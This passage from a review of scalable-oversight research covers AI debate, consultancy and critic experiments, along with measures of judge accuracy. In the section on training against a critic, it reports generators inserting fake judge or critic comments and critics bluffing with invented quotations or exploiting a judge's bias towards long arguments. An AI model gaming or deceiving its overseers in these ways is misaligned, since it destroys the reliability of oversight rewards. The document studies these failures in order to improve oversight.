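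Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and four models acted as judges. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. In a more demanding test, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a judge who saw the question and both options but got no help.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, hidden article | Debate compared with no help, no hidden text |
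|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate helped mostly on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, and even there every judge did better when it could read the article itself. On tasks without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 gained little or nothing from debate. These are the judges most relevant to scalable oversight on such tasks, because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepares models to answer questions directly and not to judge debates, so some practice at judging might help.

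Cutting the debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference. This is mildly discouraging because the case for debate depends on rebuttals, and a single round of simultaneous arguments has none.

### When the AI chooses its side

In these debates and consultancies, the experimenter decided which answer each AI defended. Kenton and colleagues also tested having the AI defend the answer it would have chosen itself. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct one of the two answers on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

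A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50% when the experimenter assigns the answers, but 88%, 84% or 71% when the AI chooses them. An accuracy of 80% when the AI chooses therefore doesn't show that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by the consultant when it had chosen the right answer and when it had chosen the wrong one. In open debate, one AI chose its answer and an opponent defended the other. Compared with open consultancy, judges did somewhat worse when the first AI was right, but much better when it was wrong.

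Overall accuracy can hide this, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose the AI is right on 84 of 100 questions. A consultancy judge who agrees with it 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, gives about 81 correct verdicts. A debate judge who agrees with 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones gives about 79. The two judges have nearly the same accuracy, but the first approves about 15 of the AI's 16 wrong answers and the second approves 8. A judge who agreed with every answer would give 84 correct verdicts and catch no errors.

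The opponent in Kenton's open debates had an unusual advantage because whenever the first AI was wrong, the only other answer was right.

### Human judges with false beliefs

Judges outside the laboratory often have opinions before they hear any arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research and concluded such flights were not viable.

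The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. In the main debate experiment, 92 people each picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Neither the initial accuracy of 41.3% nor the final accuracy of 57.6% differs significantly from 50% in a group of 92. The improvement is significant because the same people answered twice. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing again, they would have abandoned right and wrong answers about equally often, as they did in consultancy, where 16 of 39 people gave up a wrong answer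 and 18 of 41 gave up a right one. The consultancy judges' average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate judges still ended up not far above chance, at 57.6%. They would get that score by knowing 15% of the answers and guessing the rest. Their starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Those with false beliefs improved from 20% before the debate to 44% after it, which is still below chance.

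Carro and colleagues found that combining judges helped. They formed groups of three people who had seen the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, found a similar contrast between debate and consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

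Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

In other runs, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. With a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% before the debates to 93% after them, and with a false belief it fell from 13% to 8%. Its average across both conditions was 52% before and 51% after. An average near 50% can therefore come from judges who firmly hold opposite views as well as from judges who are guessing.

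Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This fits the results from the hidden articles and those from the model judges, which already knew most of the facts in question.

### When the right answer may be missing

In all of these experiments, exactly one of the two answers was supposed to be right, because someone who knew the answer had built the pair. A judge who sees one answer refuted can therefore safely pick the other, but outside an experiment both answers may be wrong.

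Suppose two AIs debate which blood-pressure drugs often cause a dry cough, and one proposes angiotensin receptor blockers while the other proposes calcium channel blockers. The first can truthfully say that calcium channel blockers seldom cause a cough, and the second that doctors prescribe angiotensin receptor blockers to patients whose previous drug made them cough. Both refutations are sound because both answers are wrong, but the judge still has to pick one of them.

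Suppose that in 100 debates the pair contains a right answer 70 times, and that the judge picks it in 90% of those cases. An experiment that used only pairs that contain a right answer would measure an accuracy of 90%. Across all 100 debates, however, only 63 verdicts would be right. The judge would miss a right answer in 7 debates, and in the other 30 both answers would be wrong, so even a perfect judge would be right only 70% of the time.

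The chance that the pair contains a right answer depends on how accurate the AIs are and how often they make the same mistakes. If each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least one is right 84% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 60%.

The original game partly protects against pairs of wrong answers, because an AI that knows the right answer can propose it and win. Training should therefore make such pairs rarer, provided that one of the AIs knows the answer and the judge can recognise it. When an experimenter assigns the answers, however, an AI told to defend calcium channel blockers can't switch to ACE inhibitors.

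Both answers can also be right. If one AI says "ACE inhibitors" and the other says "drugs like lisinopril", either verdict is correct, but an answer key that lists only one of them will count the other as an error. In training, one of the two right answers would lose. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they read 12 debates about common misconceptions that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 6 of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had used a reading that supported its answer. They had selected these debates because the judge failed, so ambiguity is probably less common among the questions as a whole. Khan and colleagues used only questions that annotators had rated unambiguous, but that is hard to do with a question nobody has answered yet.

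Finally, the AIs may agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected real disagreements by having two strong models answer difficult multiple-choice questions separately and keeping the 620 cases where exactly one was right. Two weaker models acted as judges. On their own, they picked the right answer from the full list 19.6% of the time on average. After the strong models debated, the judges were right 49.2% of the time.

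On average, the debates helped no more than cutting the list to two answers would have, even though the improvement looks large. A judge who chose at random between the two debated answers would have scored 50%. Scores ranged from 33% to 69%, depending on the judge, the debaters and the questions.

Jiang and colleagues then let the two strong models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers. The models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judges' average accuracy rose to 62.1%. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini endorsed their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it hardly acted as a check. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong models, about four in ten of the answers GPT-4o-mini endorsed were wrong, even though one of the two models had started with the right answer every time. A judge that always sided with the more accurate model in each pair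 would have averaged 64.6%, slightly better than the judges did with either method.

### Adding "neither"

In most of these debate experiments, the judge had to pick one of the two answers. Jiang's judges could reject both, but only by choosing another option from the benchmark's list, and open questions have no such list. Michael's judges could report probabilities, but the two had to add up to 100%. A judge who was certain that both answers were wrong could do no better than report 50% for each, just as a judge who had no idea would.

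A "neither" option would remove that restriction, but it helps only if judges use it more often when the right answer is missing. In the example of 100 debates, suppose the judge says "neither" in 60% of the 30 debates without a right answer and, by mistake, in 10% of the 70 with one. Suppose also that the judge finds the right answer in 90% of the remaining 63 debates that have one, as before.

| | Forced choice | With "neither" |
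|---|---|---|
| Right answers endorsed | 63 | about 57 |
| Wrong answers endorsed | 37 | about 18 |
| "Neither", correctly | – | 18 |
| "Neither", by mistake | – | 7 |
| Share of endorsed answers that are right | 63% | 76% |

The judge endorses half as many errors and about six fewer right answers. This is an improvement if endorsing an error does more harm than withholding a reward. But if the judge says "neither" equally often whether or not the right answer is present, it only endorses fewer answers, and 63% of them are still right.

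The extra option also makes the judge's task harder, because the judge now needs a cutoff, as in accept/reject. Judges who struggle to set a cutoff for a single answer are likely to struggle here too.

To test the "neither" option, experimenters would have to include pairs in which both answers are wrong. If "neither" were never correct, judges would soon learn to ignore it. If it were correct 30% of the time, a judge who always chose it would score 30%, so experimenters would need to compare results with that figure as well as with the 33% expected from guessing among three choices. The share of such pairs should also resemble the share in real use, which nobody knows without reference answers.

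Letting the judge say "neither" would also change the debaters' incentives. If both AIs lose when the judge says it, the game is no longer zero-sum, and two AIs with wrong answers would both gain from not pointing out the worst flaws in each other's answers. A developer could avoid this by rewarding an AI for showing that both answers are wrong.

In a related proposal for questions that are too hard to settle, Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward an AI that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. For example, an AI might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and its opponent would have to name an advantage that settles the matter. They warn that debate becomes useless if claiming ignorance always wins. A claim of ignorance differs from "neither" because one of the two answers may well be the best even if nobody can show it.

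### Accuracy or incentives

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to measure an oversight method. They imagine a protocol in which the judge always believes the answer the AI picks. This protocol involves no oversight, but it would score over 90% on a sample of school mathematics problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of them. The AI would receive the same reward if it started lying.

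They also object to using assigned consultancy as the baseline, because if debate beats it, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question, with the AI arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The measure is

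agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

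The table compares that consultancy with blind trust and a hypothetical debate. The third column is for an AI that argues for the true answer 90% of the time.

| Protocol | p(true) and p(false) | Average probability on the true answer | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes everything | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Debate | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

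The two measures rank the protocols in opposite orders. Blind trust gives the best verdicts as long as the AI is honest, but gives it no incentive to stay honest. Debate gives the worst verdicts but the strongest incentive for honesty. Someone who only wants good answers from today's models might reasonably choose a protocol by its verdicts, while someone designing a training reward should look at the incentives.

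The change of measure makes little difference for debate. When two identical debaters argue simultaneously, the judge reads the same exchange whichever of them is honest, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The agent score difference then contains the same information as the judge's own score. The criticism mainly affects comparisons with consultancy and other methods.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, replacing the logarithm with a quadratic score that has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge without help 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Consultancy was much worse than no help, and debate was slightly better. When the scores are converted back to probabilities, debate raised the average probability on the true answer from about 81% to between 84% and 86%.

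A good average can also include questions on which an AI does better by lying. If the difference is +1 on nine questions and −2 on a tenth, the average is +0.7, but an AI that learns to tell the questions apart will lie on the tenth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future work also examine the worst cases.

Their method also relies on models that argue for a false answer when told to, and these may lie less skilfully than an AI that has learned to deceive. The experimenter must still know which answer is true. If both answers in a pair are wrong, the AI has no true answer to defend, and the agent score difference is undefined.

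## Judging one generated answer

When an AI writes its own answer and the judge accepts or rejects it, nobody has to supply a distractor. The judge can also reject a wrong answer without endorsing another wrong one, which a forced choice between two options does not always allow. But the judge has to set a cutoff for accepting an answer, and two judges with the same knowledge may set it differently. Signal detection theory treats a judge's readiness to accept answers separately from the ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

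### Sensitivity and threshold

The theory treats the judge's impression of an answer as a number. Right answers tend to produce higher numbers than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap because judges miss some flaws and distrust some sound answers. In the standard version, the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The judge's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The judge accepts every answer whose number is above a threshold.

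*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives formulas for estimating both quantities from a judge's record:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and it is negative when the judge is lenient.

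If a judge has a d′ of 1 and sets the threshold at the midpoint, half a standard deviation from each centre, it accepts 69% of right answers and rejects 69% of wrong ones. If the judge lowers the threshold to the centre of the wrong answers, it accepts 84% of right answers and half of the wrong ones.

| Judge with d′ = 1 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if half the answers are right |
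|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased threshold | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Lenient threshold | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| Strict threshold | 50% | 16% | 67% |
| Picks the better of one right and one wrong answer | – | – | 76% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in the first two rows, although the lenient judge accepts 50 wrong answers in every 100 and the unbiased judge only 31.

The last row describes the same judge doing an easier task. Given one right and one wrong answer, the judge forms an impression of each and picks the answer with the higher one, so it needs no threshold. The difference between the impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2. The judge is therefore right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An unbiased judge of single answers is right with probability Φ(d′/2). With a d′ of 1, these probabilities are 76% and 69%. To reach 76% on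 single answers, a judge would need a d′ of 1.41.

Scores of 76% in one study and 69% in another aren't enough to conclude that the first judge was better, or that comparing answers made the judge more perceptive. The same arithmetic explains part of a difference Krumdick and colleagues found. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its κ was 0.30 when it chose between two responses and 0.16 when it judged one. If half the single responses had been right and GPT-4o's threshold had been unbiased, the theory would predict a fall from 0.30 to about 0.21.

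### When most answers are right

Accuracy becomes even less informative when the AI is usually right. If 90% of its answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, while the unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is still right only 69% of the time. With the threshold that maximizes accuracy, that second judge would be right 90.1% of the time but would accept about 96% of the wrong answers.

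The best threshold also depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose, as in the earlier example with an expert, that accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If 90% of answers are correct, the judge does best by accepting about 86% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, close to the lenient row of the table. A judge may therefore be right to be lenient with a reliable AI, but the same leniency becomes dangerous if the AI gets worse.

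Researchers use other measures to avoid rewarding a judge for always giving the same verdict. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers the judge rejects, TN the wrong answers the judge rejects, and FP the wrong answers the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for each verdict:

F1 for accepting = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for rejecting = 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN)

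The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts at once:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth.

| Judge of 100 answers | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right: accepts everything | 90% | 0.47 | 0 (by convention) |
| 90 right: accepts 81 of them, rejects 8 of the 10 wrong | 89% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
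| 50 right: accepts 45 of them, rejects 40 of the 50 wrong | 85% | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Macro-F1 and MCC both penalize the judge who accepts everything, but they also depend on the share of right answers. The judge in the second and third rows has the same error rates, and only that share differs. The two measures therefore compare judges fairly only on the same answers, or at least on similar mixtures of right and wrong answers.

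The share of answers a judge accepts is also a poor estimate of how often the AI is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An AI that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time appears to be right 87% of the time. The estimate is unbiased only when the AI is right 75% of the time. An experimenter who knows the judge's two acceptance rates can correct the estimate. If the judge accepts 60% of the answers, the AI's true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The paper estimates these rates from answers that people have labelled. In scalable oversight, people can label only the easier questions, and a judge may make more errors on the rest.

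### Judges who accept too readily

Model judges tend to be lenient, as Chandak's and Lin's experiments showed. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found an extreme case when models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% has a d′ of about 1.1. With a neutral threshold, it would recognise about 71% of each kind, so much of the failure to catch invalid feedback comes from the threshold. Letting a minority of judges veto an output worked better than a majority vote, but it did not fully compensate for how rarely individual judges objected.

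In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. This is weaker evidence of leniency, because that proportion also rises with the number of wrong answers in the test.

An AI can make judges more lenient by explaining its answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation supporting it. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. With a step-by-step explanation, they rejected 28.6% of wrong answers and 11.7% of right ones. The judges' threshold moved 0.45 standard deviations towards acceptance, with no clear change in average d′. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers, which nearly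 offset the additional wrong answers they accepted.

Plain justifications had about the same effect on judges as arguments using 41 persuasion techniques. Generic text that offered no support for the answer made judges slightly stricter, so the content mattered. Some judges accepted wrong answers even when they could answer the question themselves. On a set of easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 77% of wrong answers when given persuasive arguments, down from 84%. Telling the judges to be conservative helped some of them a great deal but did not help others.

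A detailed marking scheme doesn't always prevent leniency either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a Polish study of an exam for public-procurement judges. A model that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee had failed all three, with scores between 8 and 37.

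### Scoring answers separately or side by side

When a judge scores two answers separately, the scores can be too coarse to show which is better, though in theory picking the higher score should work as well as comparing the answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses both ways. It used only about 20 different values when scoring responses separately from 0 to 100, so 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it saw both responses together.

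Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored higher achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while having GPT-5 compare the two responses directly achieved 61.2%. When the separate scores tied but one response was better according to the reference labels, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its separate scores did not show. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raised the overall results, and Landesberg found less consistent gains when the judge had to choose among four responses.

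Direct comparison also helped in *V1* (2026), where GPT-OSS-20B judged which of its own programs were correct. *V1* measured this only on problems where the model had written both correct and incorrect programs, so a correct one was always available.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made the opposite recommendation. They took responses that four open models had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges switched their preference to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored the responses separately. When two responses were equally good by design, their separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while direct comparisons ended in a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the judges could declare one.

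Both results may occur because a judge who sees two answers together looks for a difference between them. This helps when one answer is better, as in most of Landesberg's pairs, but misleads the judge when the only difference is style. A low flip rate does not prove good judgment, because a judge whose scores barely respond to anything will seldom change its preference.

Choosing the better of two answers can also distract a judge from checking whether the pair itself is faulty. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had models check pairs of sentences in which one was supposed to be grammatical and the other not. In one benchmark, 5.5% of pairs were faulty, but a panel of models that chose the better sentence flagged only 1.7% of pairs. Models that rated each sentence on its own caught more faulty pairs but also flagged many sound ones.

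Choosing the better answer has a further drawback in training, because when both answers are wrong, one still earns the full reward. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried this format with mathematics solutions, giving a reward of 1 to the solution the judge preferred and 0 to the other. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would protect the judge from a convincing wrong one. The experiment was preliminary and had no separate validation data, but it is the most direct evidence here on the two formats as training rewards.

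### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a critic instead of a second answer. In their proposer-critic debates, the proposer and critic were copies of one strong model, and the judge was a weaker model. The tasks were 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 976 competitive-programming problems, for which hidden tests checked whether a program was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

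The critic raised macro-F1 significantly in three of the five pairings. The last column shows how often the judges did their own checking, according to a review of transcripts where they reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% and 98% |
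| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% and 53% |

The gains on the logic puzzles are imprecise, with confidence intervals running from about 6 to 26 points. The experiment could also have missed gains of 3 to 5 points in the last two pairings.

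In the three successful pairings, wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, apparently as a share of all verdicts, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. A stricter threshold alone would have made the judges reject more correct answers too. The clearest sign that judges became better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones comes from adding only the critic's opening statement to the bare solution. Qwen3.5-35B's acceptance rate then fell by 35 points for wrong solutions and rose by 1.8 points for correct ones. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had been rejecting too many correct solutions. The opening statement raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

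### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong and the judge checks what the critic says. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this generation-verification gap does not explain why only three pairings benefited.

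*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their own work, gives an example of each outcome. One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program did not detect totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1, the judge worked through a tree with three nodes and a requested total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

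In the other example, a program gave the wrong output when n was zero, and the critic correctly identified the error. The judge appeared to test this objection in a table of checks, but the table included a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. The judge then accepted the program with high confidence.

A narrow objection helps because it gives the judge less to check. Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical example of why this can matter. A person who checks a claimed matrix product by multiplying the two matrices makes too many mistakes to meet both error targets, but five small random checks that take the same total effort meet them. The example assumes how demanding each task is. Their guarantee also depends on checks with a known chance of exposing a fault, whereas a critic chooses what to point out and may miss the fault.

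The two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because the experiment tested just five pairings. Both conditions were met in the three successful pairings and neither was met in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings also included the most capable models, which might matter in other ways.

One critique was enough to produce the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed all later speeches, macro-F1 in the successful pairings did not change significantly, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Adding a second consultant who independently wrote and defended another solution did not close the gap on the programming problems. A solution, one critique and a verdict may therefore be the simplest useful arrangement for labelling answers.

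Part of the largest programming gain came from a weak consultancy baseline. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own check, and the judge sometimes invented faults in correct programs. Removing these instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the critic's advantage shrank to 3.3 points with the original prompt and to 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, with the simpler one. A critic is therefore most useful to a judge that cannot evaluate the answer alone but can check an objection to it.

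### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models learn from the judge's verdicts, which Elasky's models did not. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise them, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. If the judge's votes gave the generator a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The critic therefore always benefited when the judge rejected a solution, whereas Elasky's critic was free to agree.

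| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers, an improvement of only two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

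The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily and the generator's accuracy declined, whereas with a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near the peak is more useful than one that reaches it briefly. The changing share of right answers is unlikely to explain the fall in MCC, because for a judge with the error rates in the earlier table, raising that share from 65% to 75% would lower MCC only from 0.70 to 0.68.

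The debate runs also used a learning rate one quarter as high, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. The resulting slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge.

Without a critic, the generator learned crude ways to win, such as inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The generator trained with a critic did not learn these tricks, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

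The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training without such restrictions would probably lead to exploitation of the judge. However, the limits also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic still learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

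Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Because the reward favoured rejection, it later rarely did so and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers, which the critic did not see, to reward it for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although another version of the model learned to classify solutions accurately when it did not have to convince anyone.

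Rebuttals helped in one case, when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a single critique. With the standard judge, replies made no difference, as in Elasky's experiments.

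### Without an answer key

Both experiments show that an oversight method can work without distractors, but someone who needs a correct answer has to ask again after a rejection.

The experimenters still needed answer keys to check whether the judges were right, and even programming tests can be faulty. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted wrong programs far more often with debate than without it. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark and found at least one problem in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the official test required nine, so it failed programs that followed the instructions.

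Judging only the final answer is also difficult in mathematics, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. If a critic correctly points out the bad reasoning, the judge should still accept the answer, but may have to solve the whole problem to know that it is right. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments for this reason and suggest grading each step of the argument instead.

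Research proposals, long documents and value judgments have no hidden tests, and neither experiment shows that a critic helps with them. Some questions may not have a single right answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models often stayed neutral when answering the questions themselves, but were much more likely to take a side when judging arguments for each position, whether they scored the arguments separately or compared them.

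## What the judge sees before answering

Before ruling on an AI's answer, a judge can first work out an answer alone. That may protect the judge from a persuasive mistake, or it may give the judge a mistake of their own to cling to. Experimenters have arranged the steps in four main ways:

- The judge answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise.
- The judge sees the AI's answer first and then gives one.
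- The judge reads arguments for every option before choosing.
- The judge never answers unaided and only accepts or rejects what the AI wrote, as in the proposer-critic experiments.

Some experiments combine these. Carro's participants, for example, picked a statement before they read the debate, and many of them started with false beliefs.

The baseline for each arrangement is deference, where the judge accepts whatever the AI answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who defers scores 75% with no effort. A judge who works carefully and scores 71% has done worse than deferring, although that judge may have caught some of the AI's errors.

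### Consulting a model at will

Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant however they liked before choosing one of four options. The questions came from MMLU and from QuALITY, whose stories participants had only five minutes to read. The results cover four people per task because the researchers excluded one person from each who, working alone, did far better than the others did.

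| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than deferring to the model would have, even with the best prompt. They were also sometimes overconfident. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the scale's maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

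Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest that part of the gain arose because people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If the gain had come from cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have ended in correct answers more often. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

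Under the knowledge-or-guess model, people alone knew about 43% of the MMLU answers and 31% of the QuALITY answers. If they had kept those answers and copied the language model on the rest, they would have scored 76% and 72% based on its accuracy with the simplest prompt, or 80% and 77% based on its best accuracy. Their real scores were 75% and 77%. The estimated scores are optimistic, because they assume that people recognise what they know and that the language model does as well on the remaining questions as on the whole set. Still, this strategy could explain the real scores without any skill at catching the language model's errors.

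A judge who knows things the model doesn't know can use this strategy to beat deference. As models learn more, that advantage shrinks.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tried to remove the advantage in their own experiments by choosing questions that most people know nothing about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two options.

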